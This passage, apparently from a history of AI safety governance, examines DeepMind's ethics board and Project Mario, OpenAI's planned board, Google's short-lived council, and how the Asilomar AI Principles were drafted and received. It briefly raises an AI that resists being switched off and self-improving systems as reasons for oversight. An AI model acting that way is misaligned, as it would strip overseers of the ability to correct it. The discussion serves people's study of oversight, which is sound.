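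That shortage did not last. *Book review*, another discussion of Mallaby's book, says that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Neural networks were starting to produce striking results that year and large companies were taking notice, though the reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description for 2012. If Thiel was even roughly right, MIRI's help brought DeepMind's start forward by perhaps two or three years.

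Those companies soon spent far more than any lab the outsiders had influenced. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. In an email of July 2017 published by OpenAI, Sutskever estimated how many graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, each competitor had:

| Laboratory | Sutskever's estimate, July 2017 | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
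| Google Brain | About 100,000 | About 170 times as many |
| Facebook's AI lab | 15,000 to 20,000 | 25 to 33 times as many |
| OpenAI | 600 | |

Sutskever added that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go program. He was guessing at his rivals' figures in a message that asked for more money, so he had a reason to make the gap look large. But the gap would still be large unless his estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Competition for researchers was just as intense. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one recruit about $1.25 million a year.

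Sutskever's explanation of recent progress also weakens the charge. He thought that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks were right, and that researchers had only lacked fast enough computers. Chipmakers would have improved their products even if no one had read Bostrom, and Google and Facebook would have bought them.

However, owning the chips is different from trying to build AGI with them, and OpenAI probably did make a difference to the effort to build AGI. The same *Book review* says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement in neural networks as they get larger, and fell behind for a while. OpenAI acted on them and presented GPT-3 in 2020. Without OpenAI, someone else would very likely have built such a model, since the computers and most of the methods were available, but it might have taken a few years longer.

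Altman's two statements are compatible on this view. In 2015 he thought AI would arrive whatever anyone did, and in 2023 he thought Yudkowsky had sped it up. The outsiders probably changed the date more than the outcome, and more through OpenAI than through DeepMind. Even a few years would matter by their own reasoning, because the danger in Legg's Halloween scenario was that AGI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

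### Builders who did not share the worry

The heads of some leading AI companies in this period were unconcerned. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. He said that machines would always serve people "unless we really mess something up", and that widespread disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster. Page, who ran Google's parent company, saw no great danger either, if Musk's testimony is accurate.

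What had reached each company by the end of 2016 differed a good deal:

| Builder | Leaders' view of catastrophic risk | What it had done about safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg had warned of it in 2009 | Employed three or four safety researchers, worked with FHI on interrupting AI systems, and asked for an ethics board |
| OpenAI | Musk and Altman gave it as a reason for founding the lab | Employed about one safety researcher and planned to become less open over time |
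| Google | Page dismissed it, according to Musk | Accepted DeepMind's ethics board as a term of the purchase; some Google Brain staff worked on safety |
| Facebook | Zuckerberg called it far-fetched | The head of its AI lab, Yann LeCun, had signed FLI's open letter |

LeCun's signature put Facebook's lab at level 2, but only for the idea that safety research was worth doing. The lab kept publishing methods for training larger networks faster. That openness was normal in academic research and helped companies recruit, but the essay forwarded to Musk had warned against it.

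Google went further than Facebook by accepting the ethics board. It accepted because it wanted to buy DeepMind, which gave DeepMind's founders bargaining power that MIRI and FHI never had. The outsiders' ideas may have reached Google through the founders, but only people building AI could make those ideas a condition of a sale.

Facebook is only one company, and it differed from DeepMind in more than its leader's opinions. It did not present itself as founded to create AGI, so a rule about building AGI safely would have seemed less relevant there. Its record is still the closest thing to a test, in these years, of what outsiders could get an AI developer to do when it was unconcerned about the risks.

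## Could sympathetic founders give outsiders real oversight?

In 2013 DeepMind's founders had bargaining power with Google because they had other possible buyers. Musk wanted to buy the company, and Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg partly to make Google hurry, as Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. The founders used their bargaining power to get two promises. Mallaby told Jack Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that the terms of the sale ruled out military uses of DeepMind's AI and required an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership.

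Most of what the public knows about that committee's fate comes from Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people. He published the story in the magazine *Colossus* in March 2026, in an excerpt from his book *The Infinity Machine*. The case is a good test of what outsiders could gain from sympathetic founders, because these founders wanted oversight and had to persuade only their owner.

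### An ethics board that met once

Early reports made the board sound powerful. The blog post *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority* quotes Jason Inofuentes of Ars Technica, who expected the board to decide how Google could use AI research. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered what DeepMind was so worried about, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity.

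Hodson later learned of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior barristers in London had drafted and both companies had signed. A person familiar with the sale said it gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and thought it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. On paper, then, the founders had obtained a level 4 norm.

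The contract covered a technology nobody had built, a weakness that was easy to miss in 2014. According to Nature World News (2016), Suleyman indicated that year that the board would concentrate on fully general systems and that the risks it was meant for were decades away. Google could therefore go years without having to give anything up. The board also included insiders, according to a source close to both companies, who told Hodson that all three founders had seats.

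It met once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX in August 2015. Musk had earlier invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, according to *The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him. But by the time he hosted the meeting, he had agreed to help start OpenAI, so he was preparing to compete with the company under review.

An oversight board can't work with this kind of rivalry. Its members can't judge whether a lab is being careful unless the lab tells them what it is building and how far it has got, and the same information would be very valuable to a competitor. DeepMind therefore had strong reason to stop talking to a board that included people like Musk.

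Outsiders could not see that the board had stalled. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and whether it had met, but got only one answer on the record, according to *deep mind* (2018), a repost of its article. Hassabis gave that answer in January 2016: "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well". If the SpaceX meeting was the only one, the board had by then been idle for five months. According to *How Google plans to solve artificial* (2016), Hassabis also said that year that the members' names would probably come out "shortly" and that he was trying to set up an external board shared by several companies. The names were still secret in 2019.

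Embarrassment was the only penalty outsiders could have imposed, and secrecy removed it. Google could let this committee lapse without comment, whereas closing a well-known one would have meant explaining the decision to journalists and its own staff.

Mallaby says that Google "kind of reneged" on the terms of the sale, which seems to conflict with Hodson's source, who thought in 2019 that the contract still protected DeepMind. Both could be right if the contract remained valid but the board it relied on did not function. The board's right to control AGI would be of little use if its members never met, and the only people likely to sue over it were the founders, who now worked for Google.

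### Three seats for outsiders

Hassabis tried again in secret from 2016 to 2019, pressing Google's leaders for an independent safety board in an effort code-named Project Mario. Under one version, the "3-3-3" plan, the board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three independents.

Suppose the board decides by simple majority, so that a proposal needs five of nine votes. If DeepMind's three members and Google's three vote as opposing blocs, whichever side wins over two of the three independents gets its way. Outsiders would then decide every dispute between the lab and its owner. But if DeepMind and Google agree, they have six votes and can ignore the independents. The plan therefore protected the public from Google as long as DeepMind's founders stayed cautious, but offered little protection from the founders themselves.

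Much would also depend on who picked the independents. If each is equally likely to side with either company, Google wins half of all disputes. If Google can choose one who always supports it, it needs only one of the other two and wins 75% of disputes. If it can choose two, it always wins. When someone asked Suleyman in 2016 what gave Google the right to choose the ethics board's members without oversight, he said he had asked Larry Page exactly the same question.

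In January 2017, while researchers at FLI's Asilomar conference were agreeing on a set of principles, Hassabis and Suleyman discussed the plan there with Page, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The talks concerned seats and votes, so an agreement could have bound a leading developer more tightly than any public statement of the period, but the talks failed.

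Hoffman was rich, knew the industry and did not work for Google, but OpenAI's launch announcement had named him as a donor. Doubts about outsiders' own incentives were one reasonable objection to the plan. Few people understood AGI well enough to oversee it in 2017, and many of those had invested in it, worked for a competitor or hoped for a grant from one. An academic with no money at stake might have been more neutral, but would have had less standing with Google's executives.

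Google's ownership was a bigger obstacle. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, more than five times the £54 million it billed to other companies in the Google group, and it could not leave Google unless someone else covered its losses. Hassabis had some power over Google because many of his researchers felt more loyal to him than to the parent company. But if he had led them out, he would have broken up the lab he had spent his career preparing to build, and some of them might have gone to Facebook or OpenAI.

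Google also had more to lose from independent control as time passed. In 2014 it promised to share control of a hypothetical technology in order to buy a small company it badly wanted. A few years later it owned the company, and DeepMind's research looked increasingly useful to the rest of its business. The founders now had less to offer in return for independent control. They would have done better to settle the board's members, powers and meeting schedule before they signed the sale.

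Page was the main ally of DeepMind's founders at Google. Millicosm concludes from Mallaby's book that Hassabis gave up control so that he could concentrate on science, and that Google's founders were by then too inactive to offset its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This suggests that oversight based on friendships can fail when those friends retire.

Hassabis's preference for privacy made things worse. Mallaby learned of Project Mario from leaks, and DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he was not allowed to publish it. A public campaign might have angered Google, but it would also have let outsiders help. FLI had shown in 2015 that it could collect thousands of researchers' signatures in a few months, but it could hardly do that for a plan the founders were trying to hide.

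### A panel that could speak but not decide

DeepMind did create one working body of outsiders, for its health business. In 2016 Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology to scrutinise work on Streams, an app meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work needed confidential medical records, and the British information commissioner later found that one of DeepMind's partner hospitals had broken the law in handling them.

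The panel's members disagreed about whether it had any power. Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he suspected the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member who doesn't work for the company. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought its independence was more radical than what Bracken wanted, because members owed the company no confidentiality and could say what they liked.

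Huppert has a point, since a director who finds something alarming usually has to keep quiet about it. But the panel could not stop Google from taking over the health division in November 2018. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services, and the takeover seemed to break that promise.

The hospitals had more leverage than the panel, which could only complain. DeepMind gave the hospitals just three days' notice of the takeover, but it also said that their contracts would not move to Google without their agreement, so they could withhold something Google wanted.

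DeepMind asked less of outsiders in its wider research. In October 2017 it announced a group of outside fellows who would offer "advice and guidance" on AI's effects on society (DeepMind, 2017). One of them was Bostrom, the best-known outsider, who had published *Superintelligence* three years earlier. He now had a formal position at the leading AGI lab, but it did not give him a vote.

### OpenAI's missing clause

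OpenAI had no parent company, so its founders could have given outsiders whatever powers they liked. Altman's plan of June 2015 had five overseers, three of whom would have had no part in running the lab. In an email of 20 November that OpenAI later published, he proposed a five-person board with only two outsiders. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would hold the other three seats and elect the outsiders by majority vote.

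The same email contains the strictest safety rule that any leading lab is known to have considered in these years. OpenAI's bylaws would have required the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would have referred to the rule, so an employee who ignored it would have been in breach of contract.

Musk replied 41 minutes later, objecting to the lab's legal structure and how it would pay people. He thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better. He did not mention the safety rule in that reply, and it is unclear whether the bylaws ever included it.

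Even if it did, it would have restrained a reckless employee more effectively than reckless founders, who had three of the five votes. It covered releasing a system but not building one or using it inside the company, although an AI that resists being switched off would be dangerous before its release. Altman also didn't say who would decide whether a technology was dangerous enough to need the board's consent, and a researcher who thought a system was harmless would see no reason to ask for it.

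Rivalry divided this board too. Within two years, its members were fighting over who would own the technology that the founders had designed the board to oversee.

### Google's week-long council

Google made its own attempt in March 2019 with an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to consider responsible AI throughout Google, including at DeepMind. Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company* describes a council of eight, including a behavioural economist and a philosopher of digital ethics, that was to meet four times that year.

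The council never met. After Google published the members' names, more than 2,000 of its employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, according to *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023).

DeepMind's board had avoided this kind of trouble by keeping its members secret, but it had achieved nothing. Google's council failed because its members were publicly known, but publishing the names was still the better choice because it exposed that Google had picked people to represent the public without asking anyone whether they were acceptable. Google could have let an outside body choose them or consulted its staff first. It could also have replaced a member without closing the whole council.

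Google had little to lose by closing it, since the council could only advise. The bodies that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google planned or created in these years differed in a way that is easier to see side by side:

| Body | Seats for outsiders | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Unknown; the three founders also had seats | Control of any AGI that DeepMind built |
| OpenAI's planned board, 2015 | Two of five | Consent before dangerous releases |
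| DeepMind's health panel, 2016 | All | Could examine the work and speak freely |
| "3-3-3" board, discussed in 2017 | Three of nine | Safety oversight of DeepMind |
| DeepMind's ethics fellows, 2017 | All | Advice |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | All eight | Advice |

Companies filled their advisory bodies entirely with outsiders but kept seats for insiders on any body whose votes might have mattered, as one would expect of companies that wanted outside opinions but also wanted to make their own decisions. This does not prove bad faith, because directors answer to shareholders and can't lightly give outsiders control of a valuable technology.

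Members of an advisory body can still resign publicly, and sometimes this works for a while. Schuett describes how nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. But they could do this only once, and their departure effectively ended the board.

### Trust or law

Hassabis came to think that governance structures do not produce safety. He told Mallaby that he can do more good as part of Google's team. If he understands the pressures a large company faces, he said, he can take part in important decisions and argue for caution.

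This argument has some merit. Every structure in the table lapsed, failed to take effect or lacked the power to stop anything, and a respected scientist inside the company may notice a danger long before a committee that meets four times a year. Mallaby also accepts that if Hassabis resigned and became a professor, the race between AI companies would continue without him.

But the evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that DeepMind's boards failed because Google did not let one operate with real power. Their failure shows that Google would not accept oversight, but it is much weaker evidence about what oversight would have done. Mallaby calls Hassabis's position a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance", since the public has to trust one man's character and his continued influence inside a company he doesn't control.

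That influence has since become harder to count on. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over the day-to-day running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who reports directly to Pichai but does not have the title of DeepMind chief executive. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". He may still be able to persuade Pichai, but he no longer makes the daily decisions about Google's most powerful AI.

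Mallaby concludes that governments have to step in, and in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) he called for regulation as soon as possible. A law would avoid the main obstacle that DeepMind's founders met, because a legislature doesn't need an owner's permission and can impose the same duty on every competitor at once. Google could not object that independent oversight would slow it down while its rivals moved ahead.

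Some of the other obstacles would remain. A regulator also has to find experts with no stake in the industry, and it has interests of its own. Goldsmith pointed out to Mallaby that a government with control of advanced AI could use it for surveillance, and Mallaby agreed that the prospect was disturbing. He has also complained that few politicians want to govern AI at all. Hassabis seems to see some role for politicians. Advisers to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told Mallaby that in 2023 Hassabis had privately urged Sunak to hold international talks on AI safety and to invite China.

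## How were the Asilomar AI Principles written, and what do they ask?

While Hassabis and Suleyman talked privately about seats on a safety board, most other attendees at the Asilomar conference worked on a public document. Two years after its open letter on research, FLI wanted AI researchers to agree on how people should develop AI, including AI far more capable than any that existed.

### From a long list to twenty-three principles

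The organisers described their method in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017):

1. They read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats and made a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, and revised the draft heavily in response.
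4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft. They improved some principles, added several more and wrote competing versions of others.
5. The organisers polled everyone on every version and kept only statements that at least 90% of participants supported.

Twenty-three statements made the final list. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who signed them, said he valued the list as a "meta-analysis" of earlier ones from Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*).

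The programme shows two afternoon discussion sessions of two hours each, so a group that went through the whole list would have had about ten minutes per principle. That may have been enough time. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, recalled in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the lunchtime groups changed a few principles but reacted to most of them with "well of course this sounds good".

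FLI's account includes no earlier drafts, rejected versions or vote totals. Participants could not easily supply these details, because the conference policy discouraged them from reporting who had said what, as Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) explains. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a stricter rule for developers lost the vote or was never proposed.

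The last principle does have a known source, the common good principle in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The Asilomar version keeps Bostrom's conditions and adds that the beneficiary must not be just "one state or organization". This addition makes it slightly more pointed than Bostrom's wording, because several organisations that hoped to build superintelligence had sent people to the conference.

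### Who took part and who signed

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 157 participants but omits Hassabis, although he gave a talk. DeepMind's other two founders attended, as did Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only listed speaker from a Chinese company. Economists, lawyers, a US intelligence research official and speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union also attended.

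The organising committee again included nobody from MIRI or FHI. Three of its seven members worked for Google, Microsoft or IBM. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all spoke during the week, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) reported that its researchers and advisers had helped develop the text.

Hassabis, LeCun, Sutskever, Amodei, Musk, Stephen Hawking, Russell and Yudkowsky all signed the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now lists 5,720 signatories, about a third of them AI or robotics researchers. The 2015 letter collected roughly twice as many signatures, but the principles were much more explicit about danger, mentioning "catastrophic or existential risks", superintelligence and AI that improves itself. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that MIRI staff had signed and highlighted the cautions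 about self-improvement and superintelligence.

### Eight principles on catastrophic risk

The principles come in three groups. Five concern research, including its goals, its funding and how researchers treat one another. Thirteen concern ethics and values and cover subjects such as safety, privacy, the use of AI in courts and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern "longer-term issues", mostly very advanced AI.

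Eight of the twenty-three bear most directly on catastrophe:

| Principle | What should happen | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Cooperation to prevent corner-cutting on safety standards | Teams developing AI | Not stated |
| Safety | AI systems are safe and secure, verifiably so where feasible | Not stated | As long as the system operates |
| Value alignment | People can be sure that a highly autonomous system's goals and behaviour match human values | Its designers, by implication | From design onwards |
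| Capability caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | "We" | While there is no consensus |
| Importance | Planning and management that match how profoundly AI could change life on Earth | Not stated | Not stated |
| Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recursive self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures | Not stated | When a system is designed to improve or copy itself rapidly |
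| Common good | Superintelligence serves all humanity and widely shared ideals | Not stated | When anyone develops superintelligence |

None of the eight principles makes anyone responsible for checking compliance. Only the race avoidance principle is plainly addressed to developers. Under it, teams should not cut corners on safety standards, but AI research had no formal safety standards, as Gizmodo pointed out at the time.

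That August, FLI published *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), in which several contributors doubted that race avoidance would work. The computer scientist Susan Craw said it would be difficult to police except "by people accepting the principle". The article also quotes Musk's warning that competitors will crush a company that doesn't race. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, argued that cutting corners on safety is selfish, because a team does it only if it expects most of the benefits for itself. Greene's argument leaves out the belief behind OpenAI's founding, that a rival's victory would be worse for everyone, and an appeal to the public good won't slow down a team that believes this.

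John Havens of IEEE was more hopeful and thought that careful companies would build better products and win more trust. If he was right, developers have a commercial reason to be careful and need the principle less, and it matters most where safety would put them at a commercial disadvantage.

The safety principle is hard to oppose; as Lin asked, "Who can object to the safety one?" Its only demanding requirement is that systems be "verifiably" safe, and the drafters limited that to cases where verification is "applicable and feasible". Thorough verification was usually not feasible for the neural networks that most leading developers were building, so those developers could comply without it.

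The value alignment principle could have been the strictest on the list. If designers must be able to assure people that a highly autonomous system will keep to human values, and nobody knows how to give that assurance, then nobody should build one. That would be close to MIRI's demand that developers abandon a project if they can't make its AI correctable. The signatories FLI interviewed interpreted the principle less strictly. Selman thought it good to try to build systems with moral principles "even if we don't know quite what they are". Lin complained to Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but had hardly discussed what those values were.

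The words "commensurate with their expected impact" in the risks principle create a different problem. Lin gave the example of a disaster that would affect everyone but has a 0.000001% chance of happening. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that comes to 75 expected deaths, which might justify a modest safety programme. Someone who also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future gets 100 million expected deaths, and could justify almost any expense.

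People also disagree about how likely the harm is. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should count ten million times as much expected harm as someone who accepts Lin's figure. Both can sign the principle and later say that their own company is doing enough.

The principle on recursive self-improvement is more specific because it describes the kind of system that needs strict controls. But it covers only systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves, so it leaves out the systems Omohundro had warned about, which would improve themselves whatever their makers intended. A developer could also decide for itself whether it had built such a system and, because the principle doesn't define "strict", how carefully to control it.

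The capability caution principle asks people to keep an open mind about how powerful AI might become, but doesn't require anyone to change their work. Signatories drew different lessons from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and concluded that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, considered the principle ordinary scientific good sense but disliked what it seemed to imply.

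### Did the 90% rule favour easy promises?

Dan Weld signed the principles because he liked their general spirit, though he rejected much of the thinking behind them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he says he was "a little bit torn" because he had concerns about the wording of many principles and thought some mattered much more than others. Of the risks principle he asked, "How could I disagree?", but it made him uneasy, since he didn't think people should spend much time worrying about AI as a threat to human survival. He was more concerned about unemployment and about terrorists using AI.

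Weld also thought that the drafters had paid too little attention to simpler systems. He believed that the danger depended more on what a system had the power to do than on how intelligent it was. An automated trading program at Knight Capital had lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, a far more intelligent program, had never hurt anyone.

He observed that many of the principles would apply equally to pesticides. Pesticides should be safe, and their makers should plan for the risks in proportion to the harm they could do. But pesticide makers generally need a regulator's approval before selling a product, and the Asilomar list has no such requirement.

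The voting rule made such details hard to include. Suppose everyone supports a statement until the drafters specify who must act, by what date and who will check, and each detail loses a different 4% of voters. Support falls to 88%, and the statement fails even though 96% of voters accept each detail.

AI companies may also have had enough people at the conference to block any statement they all disliked. If everyone on FLI's list voted, sixteen opponents could block one. The main programme lists sixteen speakers who worked at least partly for Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, IBM, Apple, Microsoft or Baidu, and other staff from these companies were in the audience. There is no evidence that they voted together, and LeCun and Legg, for example, had very different views of the danger. But a rule that threatened all their employers would have had little chance of passing, even if every academic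 and campaigner there supported it.

Some of the principles that participants approved could have constrained AI companies. One gives people the right to access, manage and control the data they generate, which could have been very expensive for Google and Facebook. Another requires that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why, but Weld noted that it is notoriously difficult to understand what deep neural networks have learned. A developer that took this principle seriously might have had to keep some of its products off the market.

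The principles don't clearly assign duties to anyone. An executive could agree that people should control their data without agreeing that her own company had to change its settings by the end of the year. The 90% rule probably did more to keep out duties for specific parties than to keep out ambitious goals.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says the groups at Asilomar were looking for "basic principles we could all agree on", which the organisers hoped would serve as aspirational goals and material for discussion. FLI could therefore fairly say that it never set out to write a set of rules. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, defended the vagueness of "beneficial intelligence". "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo. He said the important thing was for developers to think about the effects of their tools as well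 as making them faster and stronger.

There is a good case for starting this way, because FLI could not force a company to obey a stricter list, and a narrow majority for one might only have driven the companies away. The breadth of the agreement was also informative, because eight years after the AAAI panel's scepticism, at least 90% of a much larger gathering wanted strict controls on self-improving AI. FLI had chosen whom to invite, so the attendees were not a fair sample of the profession, but they included the heads of several leading laboratories.

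Aguirre's approach lets a developer choose an interpretation of the principles that it already satisfies, so outsiders have no definite standard to hold it to.

Lin thought norms could still work without legal penalties. He pointed out that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but mostly kept to it anyway, because breaking it would bring international condemnation. The comparison fits AI less well, because journalists can photograph a minefield but can't easily see that a company has shortened its safety tests. Lin was also cautious about relying on the principles, and told Conn that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

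### Complaints from people who were not there

Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent on regulation, had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. Ben Goertzel and the robot maker David Hanson were not invited either. The three had co-written a 2016 article calling for openness about advanced AI. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign the principles because he thought signing would mean accepting their omission of this transparency.

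Hibbard wanted developers to tell everyone what their advanced AI systems were for and how they worked. Two of the principles cover explanations after an AI has caused harm or helped decide a court case, and a third encourages a culture of transparency among researchers, but none gives the public a general right to know. Without one, he argued, people would have to trust the companies to interpret vague principles reasonably, and might never notice an AI shaping their opinions. He cited Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software.

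Hibbard expected two objections to openness. The first was that it would help dangerous people build AI, which had worried OpenAI's founders a year earlier. He replied that algorithms gave a competitor only a small advantage, since data was harder to get, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors, electricity and network connections. The second was that companies would lose their competitive edge, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify the loss.

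Unlike the Asilomar principles, Hibbard's proposal identified who had to disclose what, and outsiders could have seen whether a company complied. For the same reasons, it would probably have struggled to win 90% of the votes. Hibbard also did not address the risk, suggested by FHI's racing model, that openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

Other critics objected to the whole procedure. Blue and Hogan argued in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) that an invitation-only meeting let wealthy people and technology companies define the problem, and that the public could read the principles but not shape them. FLI opened an online forum about the principles only after publishing them.

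Blue and Hogan also complain that leading critics of AI's existing harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent. Their account of attendance is unreliable in places. They say Meredith Whittaker was absent, although she appears in FLI's list of participants, and they put attendance at more than 1,000. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic, spoke on a panel about law. The principles deal with privacy, liberty and courts as well as distant catastrophes.

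Their objection about power is harder to answer. A few critics in a room of nearly 160 people could not set the agenda, and the people most likely to lose their jobs or privacy to AI had no representatives accountable to them. FLI had good reason to invite the people building AI, because it wanted their agreement, but that does not explain why they should decide what counts as a benefit to everyone else.

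### The other Asilomar meeting

Molecular biologists had met at the same conference centre in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In *The Asilomar Conference*, written for MIRI before FLI's conference, Grace (2015) examined how closely the biologists' situation resembled the early work on AI safety. There were three large differences.

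In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. The proposal alarmed other scientists, and in 1974 a committee chaired by Berg publicly called for a moratorium on such research until scientists understood the hazards better. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, researchers had deliberately held back from the final steps of these experiments by the time some 140 scientists gathered at Asilomar.

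The moratorium gave biologists who wanted to get back to work a reason to accept safety rules, because the pause might continue if no rules were agreed. In 2017 the leading AI laboratories had not paused anything, so a developer who disliked every proposed principle could vote against them all and keep working. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a halt to training the most powerful models, came out in March 2023, six years after the principles.

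The biologists also had a narrower problem. They wanted to stop new organisms from escaping, and could match each kind of experiment with physical barriers and with microbes that were less able to survive outside the laboratory. Berg later attributed their success to this focus on plausible risks that experts knew how to reduce. The lawyer Alexander Capron, one of four non-scientists at the meeting, brought many of its leaders back 25 years later. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that they agreed the original meeting had worked only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions. FLI's conference covered topics from unemployment to superintelligence, and nobody knew what an adequate barrier for superintelligence would be.

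Finally, the biologists depended on a public funder. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it paid for, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Within about two years of the moratorium, the norm had reached level 4 for the laboratories the agency funded.

The 1975 meeting was hardly a victory for outsiders. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, points out that the researchers who would have to follow the rules had set the agenda, and that American politicians were already threatening to regulate them. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's main legacy as a model of scientists governing themselves. The biologists were therefore worried enough to stop, and they faced a government that might act if they didn't.

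Berg doubted that the model would work once business was involved. He wrote in 2008 that if corporate scientists come to dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Google, Facebook and OpenAI paid for their own research, so no public agency could have made them follow the Asilomar principles by threatening to withhold a grant.

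## Did the Asilomar principles change what developers did?

FLI had no grants to withhold from Google or Facebook, so the Asilomar principles could affect developers only if other people took them up. California's legislature did so in 2018. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed a resolution supporting all twenty-three principles on 25 June and the Senate passed it on 30 August, with no votes against it in either chamber.

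California's resolution endorsing the principles expressed an opinion and required nothing of anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who led the effort, hoped that the resolution would reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. In the same announcement, the institute's Jessica Cussins said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". Legislators could agree with both of them because the resolution did not require anyone to choose between these goals.

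A second attempt went less well. In June 2023 another Assembly member introduced a resolution that the California State Assembly's committee staff called "virtually identical" to the first. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the Assembly adopted it 74 to 0, but the Senate sent it to a committee and never voted on it. When the Assembly's committee considered it in July, no company or campaign group had registered support or opposition. The resolution would have cost the state nothing. A bill from the same session to regulate automated decision tools would have had practical effects, and the Assembly's appropriations committee did not let it advance.

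In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The committee's analyst wrote that the resolution did not "speak specifically to the existential threat" described in that statement. Yet the analysis reprints all the principles, including the one on "catastrophic or existential risks". The analyst apparently overlooked that principle, but may have meant only that the resolution proposed no remedy.

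### Which principles spread

The Asilomar principles soon became one set among many. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford, cites a count by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston, which found 117 documents on AI principles published between 2015 and 2020. Private companies issued more of them than any other kind of organisation, and technology companies issued the most in 2018.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 such documents, including FLI's, and sorted their contents into eleven broad principles. The five most common appear here beside their nearest equivalents on the Asilomar list:

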